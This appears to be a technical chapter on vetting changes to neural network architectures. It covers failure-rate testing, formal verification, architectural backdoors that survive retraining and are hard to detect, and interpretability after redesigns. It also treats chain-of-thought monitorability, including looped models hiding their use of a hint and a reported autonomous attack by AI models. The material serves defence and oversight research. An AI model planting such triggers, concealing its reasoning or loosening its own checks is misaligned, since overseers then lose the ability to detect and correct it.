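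There is some evidence for separate parts of the argument. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles skilfully, which shows that they had learned a different objective from the intended one. Researchers found something like internal planning in the chess program Leela, whose network represents some of its own later moves when it chooses the next one, even with no separate search program running. Neither result shows both planning and an unintended objective in the same network.

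A sceptic can also describe the CoinRun result as a shortcut, since "run right" worked on every training level. Saying the agent has an aim adds something only if the agent finds new ways to reach the same end when the usual one is blocked. Step 2 is also open to doubt, because a large collection of habits might score as well as a search and be easier for gradient descent to find. The usual reply is that a capable system that reliably brings about the wrong result is dangerous whether it plans or follows habits.

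## Checking a changed network before accepting it

A harmful change to an architecture can look much like a useful one. Suppose an agent proposes to replace the attention in one layer of a language model. The edit is 40 lines long, its stated purpose is to save memory, and average accuracy rises by 0.1 points. The change could still have a serious fault. The new layer runs on every token, so even a short edit can affect every answer. It can save memory and also do something that nobody asked for, and a rare but important ability can get worse even as average accuracy rises.

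Reviewers also have little to compare the edit with. Engineers usually choose an architecture because it worked in experiments, and often can't explain why each part is there. *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) points out that even popular copies of the standard network ResNet18 differ from the original design, and that people rarely check such copies. Networks found by automated search often contain many unexplained constants and unusual connections, so another one is hard to notice.

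### What testing can establish

Suppose a network makes no mistakes on 10,000 randomly drawn inputs. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$. Setting this chance to 5% gives

$$(1-p)^{10{,}000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{10{,}000} = 0.03\%$$

If a changed network passes 10,000 trials without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 0.03%, because a higher rate would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. In general, $n$ clean trials put the limit at about $3/n$. A single failure in 10,000 trials would raise the limit to about 0.047%. At a failure rate of 0.03%, a model that answers ten million requests a day could still fail 3,000 times a day.

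The calculation holds only if the inputs in use come from the same source as the test inputs. Suppose a network misbehaves on a pattern that occurs by chance in one of every billion ordinary inputs. The 10,000 trials have a 1 in 100,000 chance of including it, and reaching a 95% chance would take about three billion trials. The pattern's rarity in ordinary data offers no protection against an attacker who knows it, because the attacker can put it into every request.

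Comparing the old and new networks' answers on each input can reveal changes that comparing their average scores would miss. If both networks classify 95% of 10,000 images correctly, each makes 500 mistakes. They may get the same 500 images wrong, or the new network may correct all 500 old mistakes and make 500 new ones, changing the outcome for 1,000 images while the average stays the same. Counting changed answers doesn't require correct labels, so testers can also do it on unlabelled data.

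Testers can also search for failures, for example with the gradient-based attacks described in the previous section. Finding one proves that the network can fail, because anyone can run the input and see the result. An unsuccessful search is much weaker evidence and doesn't give a failure rate. The annual competition for verification tools includes SoundnessBench, a set of problems in which some networks have planted failures that the usual attacks are unlikely to find.

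### Proving a property for every input

Formal verification proves that a network has a property for every input in a stated range, instead of testing a sample of inputs. A typical property is that an image classifier gives the same label to every image that differs from a given photograph by at most 1/255 in each pixel value.

The basic technique, bound propagation, works out how large and how small each number in the network can get. Take a network with one input $x$ between −1 and 1 and two hidden neurons:

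$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, -x), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2$$

The property to prove is that $y$ never exceeds 1.5. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so simple bounds put $y$ between 0 and 2, which is too loose to prove the property. For $y$ to reach 2, both neurons would have to output 1 for the same input, but $h_1$ outputs 1 only at $x = 1$ and $h_2$ only at $x = -1$.

A better method tracks how each neuron depends on the input. On this range, $h_1$ is at most $(1+x)/2$ and $h_2$ is at most $(1-x)/2$. Adding these two bounds cancels $x$ and gives $y \le 1$, which proves the property. When sloping lines are too loose, the verifier splits the problem into cases. In this example, $h_2$ is 0 when $x \ge 0$ and $h_1$ is 0 when $x < 0$, and $y$ is at most 1 in both cases.

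Splitting makes verification slow. Each neuron is either on (its input is positive) or off, so $n$ neurons have up to $2^n$ activation patterns. For 300 neurons, that is about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Good bounds show that many neurons are always on or always off within the range, so these don't need splitting. The rest can still produce far too many cases to check.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying networks with this kind of neuron is NP-complete, which means that it is as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. One of these problems is to find true/false values that satisfy a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a neuron that computes $\max(0,\, c - a - b)$ outputs 1 when this condition fails and 0 when it holds. The sum of one such neuron per condition is 0 exactly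 when all the conditions hold, and further neurons can check that the inputs are 0 or 1. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every problem of this kind quickly. The result concerns the hardest cases, and many practical ones are easier.

### The networks that verifiers can handle

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how 13 tools did on 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. In second place, with 3,108, was Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with Claude Code. The networks varied widely in size:

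| Network | Weights | Input values |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 |
| Aircraft collision warnings | 13,000 | 5 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Classifiers for CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| VGG-16, an older ImageNet classifier | 138 million | About 150,000 |

The largest entry, VGG-16, gives too favourable an impression because there were only 18 problems for it, and in some of them only a single pixel could change. The vision transformers are closer in design to current models, but their designers had made them shallow and narrow and replaced a standard component to make them easier to verify. They classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Kimi K3, the language model described earlier, has about 37 million times as many weights as the larger of the two transformers.

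A change of architecture can improve test accuracy and still make a network harder to verify. One set of problems in the competition came from image classifiers that had been trained to be easy to verify. Before the competition, α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network. Widening one of the CIFAR-10 networks had these effects:

| | Standard width | Wider |
|---|---|---|
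| Accuracy on ordinary images | 83.54% | 85.37% |
| Accuracy proved to survive small changes | 66.04% | 60.28% |
| Images on which the verifier ran out of time | 6.58% | 14.33% |

The increase in timeouts is larger than the drop in proved accuracy, so the wider network may be just as robust, but nobody can confirm this within the time limit. When larger changes to the images were permitted, the results for the two widths were nearly equal on both measures.

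A change can make a network harder to verify even if the network still computes the same function. A program called Relusplitter rewrites a network so that its outputs stay the same but more of its neurons can be either on or off within the range of inputs being checked, which gives the verifier more cases to consider. An engineer who restructures a network for speed could do the same by accident, so it's worth running the verifier again even after such a change.

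Verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, although the winner gave only one. Ladner and colleagues hope that tools will eventually have to supply proofs that a separate program can check. Most verifiers also reason about exact numbers, but processors round them, so a proof with almost no margin may not hold when the network runs on a real machine.

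A proof also covers only the property someone has written down. For a classifier, that property can be stated precisely, as in "the label stays the same when each pixel changes by at most 1/255". Nobody has a comparable formula for "the answer is honest" or "the summary leaves out nothing important".

### When the old and new networks should agree

Some changes are supposed to leave the output alone, such as the widening and identity layers described earlier. The old network then serves as the specification, and nobody has to define good behaviour. The aim is to prove, for every input $x$ in some range $X$, that

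$$|f_{\text{new}}(x) - f_{\text{old}}(x)| \le \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the largest acceptable difference.

Here is a cheaper version of the two-neuron network, with only one hidden neuron:

$$y_{\text{new}} = 2\max(0,\, x) - x$$

Both versions output $x$ when $x$ is at least 0 and $-x$ when $x$ is negative, so they agree for every input, not just those between −1 and 1. Simple bounds computed separately for each network don't show this. They put the old output between 0 and 2 and the new one between −1 and 3, which only limits the difference to between −3 and 3. An equivalence checker does better if it treats the two networks as one larger network that takes a single input and outputs the difference. The competition's new file format can express properties that involve several networks, which makes such checks easier to set up.

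A changed classifier is guaranteed to give an input the same label if the old network's top two scores differ by more than $2\delta$, where $\delta$ is the most that any score can change. For example, if the old network scores "cat" at 5.0 and "dog" at 4.2, and $\delta$ is 0.3, the new scores are at worst 4.7 and 4.5, so the label is still "cat".

A check usually can't require the changed network's outputs to match the original's exactly, because even a mathematically correct rewrite may produce slightly different outputs on a real processor. For example, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in a different order can change the last digit of the result. In a language model, a tiny difference can occasionally change the next token, and the rest of the answer may then change too.

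A network proven equivalent to the old one also has the old one's faults, including any hidden trigger. When engineers replace attention with linear attention, they do not intend the two layers to compute the same function. They can still prove that the rest of the network is unchanged, but they need other checks for the new layer.

### Triggers hidden in the structure

An attacker can plant a hidden trigger in a network by tampering with its training data or weights. Discarding the weights and retraining on clean data removes such a trigger. Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) that a trigger can also be built into the architecture, where it survives retraining. They retrained networks from scratch on three image datasets, 50 times for each type of attack. Two kinds of trigger stored in the weights disappeared, but the architectural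 one survived on all three datasets. On a set of celebrity photographs, accuracy fell to the level of guessing whenever the trigger was present.

They also tried to make DARTS, the search method described earlier, find such architectures by rewarding it for networks that failed on the trigger. The effect was too weak to matter and vanished within a few epochs of further training. They attributed this to the limited set of operations in the DARTS search space, so the result offers little reassurance about agents that can write any code.

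Langford and colleagues generalized the threat by building 12 types of structural trigger, all of which worked every time on CIFAR-10. The median type added nine lines of code. When they trained networks with and without a trigger from the same random seed, the final weights were identical to the last bit, and an ordinary accuracy test could not have distinguished the networks.

Eleven people at one university were then asked to look for the triggers. Five were undergraduates, one was a graduate and five were doctoral candidates. They knew that a network might contain a trigger and had two minutes to examine each network's code. In 30 inspections of networks that did contain one, they found it 11 times, or 37%, and were often unsure even then. In 25 inspections of clean networks, they suspected a harmless component 10 times. They tended to distrust unfamiliar functions and unexplained numbers,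 whether or not these had anything to do with a trigger.

The 2025 Alan Turing Institute survey by Childress and colleagues misquotes this result as 37% of "professional reviewers". The figure is a share of inspections, not of people, and most of the participants were students. Langford and colleagues call their results anecdotal because the sample was so small. Experienced engineers with a whole day might do much better, although they would also face much longer programs.

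The survey also credits the study with a 96.2% success rate for a structural trigger after complete retraining on ImageNet. The 2024 version of the study reports no such experiment. Its tests of the triggers used CIFAR-10, where the success rate was 100%. The ImageNet figure may come from a later version. The 2022 experiments and a mathematical argument by Langford and colleagues both support the claim that structural triggers can survive retraining, so the claim doesn't depend on the ImageNet figure.

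It's unclear how common such triggers are outside the laboratory. Childress and colleagues report that a commercial scanner examined 4.47 million versions of models on a public website and flagged 51,700 models for problems of all kinds, including possible structural triggers. But no public analysis has shown that anyone can activate these triggers, so the survey treats them as suspicious rather than confirmed.

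### Ways to look for a hidden trigger

Many older detection methods look for neurons that behave strangely on ordinary data, or remove neurons that are rarely active. A structural trigger may leave no trace on ordinary data, and removing idle neurons may leave the fixed part of the structure in place. The survey describes other methods, with different weaknesses:

| Method | What it can find | What it can miss |
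|---|---|---|
| Comparing the final network with the intended design | Parts that nobody asked for | Triggers spread over normal-looking parts, or already in the design |
| Searching for inputs that cause sudden changes in the output | An actual trigger | Triggers that need several conditions at once |
| Training a classifier on clean and tampered networks | Networks that resemble known cases | New kinds of trigger |
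| Formal verification | Proof that nothing in a small range sets off the trigger | Inputs outside the range, and most large networks |

The comparison must use the file that will run. Software usually translates a network's code into another form before deployment, and a compromised translation program can add a trigger during that step. The source code would still be clean, but a proof about the source network wouldn't apply to the deployed one.

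A structural trigger that survives retraining has to detect something whose form doesn't depend on the trained weights. In a typical network, such information is available in only a few places, mainly near the input and the output, so reviewers can focus their search there. Langford and colleagues recommend tracing where this information goes and questioning any route that bypasses the trainable layers. Reviewers can still make mistakes, because many legitimate networks also have unusual routes.

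Another approach tested was to add small trainable layers before and after a suspect network. This disrupted the triggers, because the attacker's pattern no longer reached the network in its original form, and it reduced accuracy only slightly. However, the hidden behaviour remained, and a different pattern could still activate it.

Language models can help with the reading. In January 2024, Langford and colleagues showed six tampered networks to two chatbots. Bard did better than the students, though it also flagged harmless parts, while GPT-3.5 found almost nothing. Both models are long out of date, so the test is a poor guide to what current ones can find. A reviewer that tends to miss the same problems as the agent that wrote the code would also be less useful than an independent one.

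### Limits on detection

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that even better detectors can't catch every backdoor if some widely held assumptions in cryptography are correct. Their theorems differ according to what the tester can see.

The proof for testers who can run a network but not look inside it assumes that secure digital signatures exist. Under that assumption, an attacker can alter any classifier so that an efficient tester has only a negligible chance of finding any input on which the altered and original versions differ, because finding one would amount to forging a signature.

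Other testers can read every weight and also have the training data. For them, the theorem covers only certain simple networks, which keep their random hidden weights and train only the layers that come after them. If particular mathematical problems are hard and the attacker chooses the random numbers, no efficient test can distinguish a tampered network from a clean one. Childress and colleagues conclude that even full access to a model may not make detection reliable.

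"Efficient" excludes a tester with unlimited computing time, and neither theorem shows that every trigger is undetectable. A tester who can only run the network may miss an added component that a reader of the architecture would see. Random numbers chosen by an attacker do no harm if the defender retrains the network with new ones. Triggers built into the architecture survive retraining, but an architecture is usually far shorter than its list of weights, so people have some chance of reading it. Someone worried about tampering should therefore inspect the architecture and also train the weights independently, on trusted data and with trusted software, though hardly anyone can afford to train the largest models.

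### Requiring a proof or a test result

These checks provide evidence, but somebody still has to decide how much of it a change needs. The strictest answer is the Gödel machine from the first section, which Schmidhuber describes as mathematically optimal. It is a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for improvements. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), it makes a rewrite only after proving that this increases its expected utility, a number that measures how well it achieves its goal. Roughly, it must prove that

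$$E[u \mid \text{rewrite now}] > E[u \mid \text{keep the current code and continue searching}]$$

Here $u$ is the utility and $E$ is its expected value. The comparison includes the option of waiting, so a small improvement now has to be worth more than the chance of finding a better one later.

The proof is only as reliable as the assumptions it starts from. To prove that a new layer will improve an image classifier, a Gödel machine would need a mathematical description of the photographs that people will give the classifier, which nobody has. It would therefore reject almost every change described in the earlier sections, including the good ones, because the evidence for them is experimental. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* notes that a practical version was not feasible until language-model agents arrived, and later systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine dropped the requirement for a proof.

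*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) replaces proofs with tests. Its coding agents edit their own code, which is the software around a language model, not the architecture of a neural network. The system selects an agent from an archive, lets it produce a modified version and tests the result. The archive keeps many different agents, so later changes can start from an older design if a recent one leads to no further improvement. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which also takes into account how well an agent's descendants perform.

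Tests allow much faster progress, but errors can add up. If each accepted change independently has a 5% chance of being harmful, the chance that 50 changes are all harmless is $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%. An archive makes it possible to return to an earlier network if somebody notices the harm. The Two-Gate rule from an earlier section is a compromise, since it accepts test results but requires a margin large enough for a statistical guarantee.

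The Darwin Gödel Machine can't change how it maintains its archive or selects parents. Its developers leave this for future work, but some other systems, including Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, can edit the procedure that modifies them. A machine that required a proof for each change could safely rewrite even its own acceptance rule, as long as its assumptions were true. But a system that relied only on tests could loosen its rule, so people should prevent it from changing the tests and thresholds.

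### A checklist for replacing an attention layer

The following invented example returns to the agent's 40-line edit, which would replace full attention with a linear version in layer 12 of a 24-layer model. The first checks need little computation and can end the review early. The new test questions come late because they become less useful once anyone has used them to make a choice.

1. Write down the purpose and the limits before seeing any results. The new layer must reduce the memory needed for long texts by at least 4%, about one layer's share. Average accuracy may fall by at most 0.5 points, and retrieval from long texts by at most 2 points. The agent can't edit these limits or the tests.

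2. Compare the old and new networks in the form that will actually run. Only layer 12 should differ. If the other layers were frozen, their weights should be identical. The review stops if there is an unexplained difference anywhere else.

3. Read the new code and trace what reaches the layer. It should receive the output of layer 11 and nothing else from the network. If it also reads the original tokens, or contains a constant that nobody can explain, the agent has to justify this or take it out. The team then trains the new layer itself, with its own random numbers.

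4. Prove what the design allows. Linear attention isn't equivalent to full attention, so there is no point in trying to prove that the whole network is unchanged. But the team can show from the code that no token affects the results for earlier ones. It can also put the old layer back into the new network and confirm that the original outputs return, apart from rounding.

5. Try to make the network fail. The team uses random tokens, rare languages, repeated phrases and texts longer than those in training, and runs both versions on each. It investigates every large difference, since an unusual failure may be a symptom of a more general one.

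6. Run both versions on 10,000 new questions and measure memory on the actual hardware. The new version gets 70 questions wrong that the old one got right, and gets 50 right that the old one got wrong. Accuracy has therefore fallen by 0.2 points, with a 95% margin of about 0.2 points either way. This is within the limit, and the memory target is met.

7. Look at each important group of questions separately. Of the 10,000 questions, 500 require finding a fact in a long text. The new version loses 40 of these and gains 5, so retrieval has fallen by 7 points, with a margin of about 2.6. Even the favourable end of that range is well over the limit of 2 points.

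8. If every limit is met, release the new version to a small share of users and keep the old one ready. Here the team rejects the change, although the average looked fine.

The agent can propose the same layer in another position, because earlier work found that full attention matters much more in some layers than in others. The team would then restart from step 2, with new questions for steps 6 and 7.

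## Effects of a new architecture on monitoring and re-testing

The review of the 40-line edit covered the new network's code and answers. Developers also look at the numbers inside a running model and read the reasoning it writes down. A new architecture can interfere with both methods, sometimes without changing any of the model's answers.

### Tools fitted to one network

A probe is a small classifier that reads a network's internal values. To detect harmful requests, for example, researchers record the values at one layer for many harmful and harmless requests, then fit weights that separate the two groups. Suppose the layer has two units and the probe gives a warning whenever

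$$3h_1 - h_2 > 2$$

For values of 2 and 1, the left side is 5, so the probe gives a warning. If an engineer swaps the two units along with all their connections, the network's output stays the same, but the probe now computes 3 × 1 − 2 = 1 and gives no warning. The Star Elastic method described earlier begins with this kind of reordering.

Sparse autoencoders, which Zhuo and colleagues used to study experts, are fitted to a network in the same way. In a common form, they turn a layer's values $x$ into a long list of features $f$ and then try to rebuild $x$ from it:

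$$f = \max(0,\, Wx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = Df, \qquad \text{loss} = |x - \hat{x}|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The last term keeps most features at zero, so that people can name each remaining feature by looking at the text that activates it. The fitted weights $W$, $b$ and $D$ belong to one layer of one network.

Some changes leave some of these tools usable. If the 40-line edit replaces layer 12 and the other weights stay frozen, layers 1 to 11 compute the same values as before for any given text, so tools fitted there still work. Tools fitted to layer 12 or later need checking and probably refitting.

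### From transformers to recurrent models

After a larger change, such as replacing a transformer with a recurrent model, the methods may not work even when refitted. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) tested probes, steering vectors (which push a model towards some behaviour) and the tuned lens (which reads a provisional next token from a middle layer) on the recurrent models Mamba and RWKV. Most of the methods worked, but the researchers had to compute the vectors and train the lenses and probes again for these models.

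Mamba and transformers also seem to learn similar features. *Towards Universality* (2024) trained separate sparse autoencoders on Mamba and on Pythia, a transformer, with 24,576 features for each layer. It ran a million tokens through both models and matched each Pythia feature to the Mamba feature whose activity correlated best with it. Most Pythia features had a similar counterpart. Each search covered 24 layers, or about 590,000 candidates, so some rare features could have matched by chance.

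Nagaraj (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, made a similar comparison on ten million tokens and found no systematic difference between the two kinds of model, although Mamba had more "junk drawer" features that mixed unrelated oddities of formatting. Nagaraj attributes this to Mamba's limited memory. That explanation is hard to test because the study compared only one small model of each type, and the two also differed in size. Matching features could still save work after a change of architecture, because the old feature's name is a reasonable first guess for the name of its match in the new model.

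Methods that depend on attention are harder to transfer. In a transformer, attention weights show how strongly each token draws on each earlier one. A recurrent model keeps no such record because it blends its inputs into a memory. Suppose the memory halves its old value at each step and adds the new input. Inputs of 4, 2 and 6 leave a memory of 8, and so do inputs of 0, 4 and 6, so the final value doesn't show which inputs produced it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, lists tracing causes across such updates as a question that earlier work on transformers has not addressed. Researchers have begun to build new tools for this, such as the sparse autoencoders for recurrent memory in *WriteSAE* (2026).

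### What written reasoning gives an overseer

Current language models usually write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer a hard question. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. A chain of thought helps with monitoring because it can reveal a plan before the model acts on it, and people can read it without fitting a probe.

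According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reading a model's chain of thought can detect misbehaviour far more effectively than watching only its actions and outputs. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor. Investigators also relied on chains of thought after several OpenAI models autonomously attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. The policy researcher Peter Wildeford told Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, that reading them was one of the few ways to reconstruct what had happened.

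A model's written reasoning can leave out what actually decided its answer. It is most informative when the model can't solve the problem without writing things down, which depends partly on the architecture.

### Counting the steps between words

A transformer with 48 layers produces each token by running those layers once, in order. A value from layer 30 can feed layer 31 for later tokens, but it can't go back to layer 1. To start again at the first layer with an intermediate result, the model has to write a token and read it back in. A calculation with more than 48 sequential steps therefore has to pass through text.

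A looped model sends its internal values through the same layers several times before it writes anything. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, give the effective depth as

$$L_{\text{eff}} = L_{\text{fixed}} + T \cdot L_{\text{loop}}$$

where $L_{\text{loop}}$ layers run $T$ times and $L_{\text{fixed}}$ layers run once. Ouro-2.6B, a model from ByteDance, loops all of its 48 layers four times, for a depth of 192. Huginn has four fixed layers and four looped ones, so 32 loops give it a depth of 132.

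| Arrangement | Layers in sequence | Text that people can read on the way |
|---|---|---|
| 48 layers, one pass | 48 | None |
| 48 layers, four loops | 192 | None |
| 48 layers, one pass per token, 1,000 tokens of reasoning | 48,000 | One token after every 48 layers |

Suppose a problem takes 150 sequential steps and each layer can do one. The ordinary network needs four passes, so it has to write at least three intermediate tokens. The looped network can finish in a single pass and write only the answer. An ordinary network with 192 layers could do the same, so the difference comes from depth, however the designers achieve it. Loops make depth easier to add because they don't require storing more weights.

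Other designs reason by feeding a vector, or list of numbers, back into the network where an ordinary model would feed back a token. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits of information, while a vector of 2,048 16-bit numbers can hold 32,768 bits. The model can also repeat this step many times, so its unwritten reasoning can go on much longer than a few loops would allow.

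### Why developers want these designs

Looping most clearly reduces memory use, since an ordinary network as deep as Ouro-2.6B would have to store about four times as many layers. Kahn reports that looping can also reduce the computing power needed for each prompt. The loops themselves don't do this, because running 48 layers four times takes about four times as much computation per token as running them once. Any reduction has to come from using a smaller model or writing fewer tokens. In the example above, 1,000 tokens of reasoning take 48,000 layer runs without looping, so the looped model uses less computation only if it needs fewer than 250 tokens. The efficiency gain can then come from writing less, which also leaves less text to read.

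In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) warned that looped architectures might reduce the need to put intermediate steps into words. At the time, no leading company was known to use such a design. The group, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK institute, recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability, because it may be fragile.

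In September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had used loops in part of its Astra model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Korbak's co-authors, replied that Astra's depth was "within a factor of two of GPT-4" (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). If so, Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning on hard problems. Several experts who spoke to Kahn worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might copy the method and add more loops.

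### Tests on looped and vector-based models

Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang tested whether extra loops make a model's written reasoning less informative. They gave two Ouro models questions with the right answer presented as the user's guess. In the hardest conditions, they also told the models to hide their use of the guess. Another language model judged whether the Ouro model acknowledged in its written reasoning that it had relied on the guess.

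The score accounts for answers that would have been right without the hint. If a model is right 40% of the time without the hint and 80% with it, at least half of its correct answers with the hint depend on it. A monitor that flags 30% of the correct answers gets a score of 0.3 / 0.5 = 60%. Scores are capped at 100%.

Ouro normally runs four loops. With eight, the smaller model's scores fell on three of the eight tasks when it was told to conceal the hint:

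| Task | Four loops | Eight loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

In one logic problem, the model with four loops discussed matching the user's guess. With six loops, it used the guess as a check, and with eight, it gave the same answer without mentioning the guess. The other five tasks showed no consistent decline. Changes in accuracy or in the length of the reasoning did not explain the pattern.

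The experiment changes only the number of loops, so it is good evidence about that factor. But Ouro was trained with four loops, so running it with eight may produce behaviour that a model trained with eight would not show. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) found in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* that two extra loops already made the original Ouro models slightly worse at predicting the text of a prompt.

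A second comparison found no general disadvantage for looped models. Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice, averaged 78.8% when told to conceal the hint. Six ordinary models of similar size or depth averaged between 66.2% and 79.3%. They differed in training data and much else, so the comparison could easily have missed a small effect of looping.

A monitor can also decode a provisional token after each loop, because every loop ends at the point where the network normally produces a token. Olszowiec and colleagues did this for eight models and found that in six of them, between 76% and 89% of the tokens in an answer were already settled after the first loop. In Huginn, only 33% were settled by then, and reaching 90% took 8 to 11 of its 16 loops. A monitor could concentrate on the tokens that change late, but a series of provisional tokens doesn't explain why the prediction changed.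 Fitted tools can also fail. Olszowiec and colleagues cite a test in which a lens fitted to the whole loop broke down at the boundaries between Ouro's loops and worked for only about two loops in Huginn.

A model that reasons in vectors leaves even less text for an overseer to read, but how much this harms monitoring may depend on what else the overseer can see. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, compared written and vector-based reasoning on mathematics and question answering. How well monitors detected reliance on a hint depended more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning was written or in vectors. This is encouraging for developers, who have that access, but less so for outsiders who see only text.

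### Architecture and pretraining

Astra's written reasoning reveals less than that of earlier OpenAI models, but this doesn't show that loops are the cause, because Astra is also more capable. A better-trained model can solve more in the same number of layers, just as a practised person can do in their head a sum that a beginner has to write down.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied what makes models easier or harder to monitor through their written reasoning. It measured this indirectly, by testing how well a model reasons without writing anything and how well it can control what its written reasoning shows. Some architectural changes improved unwritten reasoning, as did lower perplexity after pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text). Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase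 control. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they get more intelligent.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, also treats architecture as an addition to the effect of pretraining. Avoiding loops would therefore remove one cause and leave the other. This matters for architecture search too, because many searches reward better text prediction. They may favour networks that need to write less, even if nobody has asked for that.

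The UK institute, which has tested leading models before release, reports in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than it had expected. These results show that the problem is growing, but not how much of it comes from architecture, because the finished models they describe differ in many ways at once.

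### When a changed model counts as new

If a change can affect monitoring without affecting accuracy, somebody has to decide which changes require new tests. Existing rules differ on this, and most are based more on capability or computation than on structure.

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, which covers the most powerful models, requires a company's report on a model to outline the model's architecture and explain how the model differs from the company's others. The company must update the report if it has reason to believe its case for the model's safety no longer holds, for example after further training or an increase in the computation used to produce answers. The code also allows less work for a model similar to one already shown to be safe, if no known difference,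 including one in architecture, could foreseeably increase the risk.

The European Commission's separate guidelines for such models use a cruder rule of thumb. An outside company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Puzzle's final training stage used about 0.3% as many tokens as Llama's original training, so a company could redesign much of a model's attention mechanism and stay far below that threshold.

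The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a full assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one fully assessed. It defined this as a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which counts both computation and better methods. Six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements also triggered an assessment. Architecture counted only through its effects, so a design that made training twice as efficient would count as a factor of two and would need another doubling from elsewhere to reach the threshold.

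OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers new frontier models and smaller updates that are unexpectedly capable. It also covers significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, if they make earlier reports on its capabilities or safeguards inapplicable. It doesn't list a change of architecture as a separate trigger.

Under the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on predetermined change control plans, a manufacturer of a medical device that uses AI can describe future changes when it first applies for approval. The plan states what will change, how the manufacturer will make and test each change, and the risks and benefits. Changes that follow the approved plan need no new application. Under the guidance, the manufacturer should justify any architectural changes made during retraining.

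| Rule | What calls for a new assessment | Role of architecture |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Reason to doubt the existing case for safety | Described in the report, and part of the comparison with a safe model |
| Commission guidelines | More than a third of the original training computation | None in the threshold |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Four times the effective compute, or six months of improvements | Counts through its effect on capability |
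| OpenAI, 2025 | A new frontier model, or a change that outdates earlier reports | Not a separate trigger |
| FDA guidance | A significant change outside the approved plan | Needs a justification within the plan |

The FDA's approach suits small, foreseeable changes, such as replacing one image-processing layer with another from a short list. It would be hard to apply to an agent that invents new layers, because the manufacturer couldn't describe them in advance.

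### Re-testing every change or setting a threshold

The Ouro results are a good reason to test every structural change. Going from four loops to eight needs no training and doesn't change the weights. When the smaller model was told to conceal the hint, the extra loops raised its average accuracy only from 66.7% to 67.2%, but its monitorability on logic problems fell by 36 points. A re-testing threshold based on training computation or accuracy would have missed this drop. A structural change can also make a probe fail without any visible sign, so a company might wrongly believe that it is still monitoring a model.

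The main argument for thresholds is that they save resources. Karpathy's agent found 20 improvements in two days. If a full assessment took a week, testing them one after another would take 20 weeks, and most of the changes would probably prove harmless. Frequent testing also uses up fresh test questions. With a threshold, evaluators can spend more time on the changes most likely to matter.

However, a threshold needs a fixed baseline. Ten changes that each raise effective compute by 15% together raise it about fourfold, but none would reach Anthropic's 2024 threshold if the company compared each version only with the previous one. Under the policy, the company instead compared new versions with the last fully tested one, which avoids this problem.

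The two approaches can also work together. The EU code provides for lighter tests at chosen points during development, between full assessments. A company could run a light test after every structural change, checking its probes on labelled examples and repeating a hint test like the one for Ouro. It could then reserve the full assessment for changes that cross a threshold or fail the light test. The logic part of the Ouro hint test has only 50 questions with four attempts each, or 200 answers per condition. That is enough to detect a fall of 36 points, but a fall of three or four points could be mistaken for noise.
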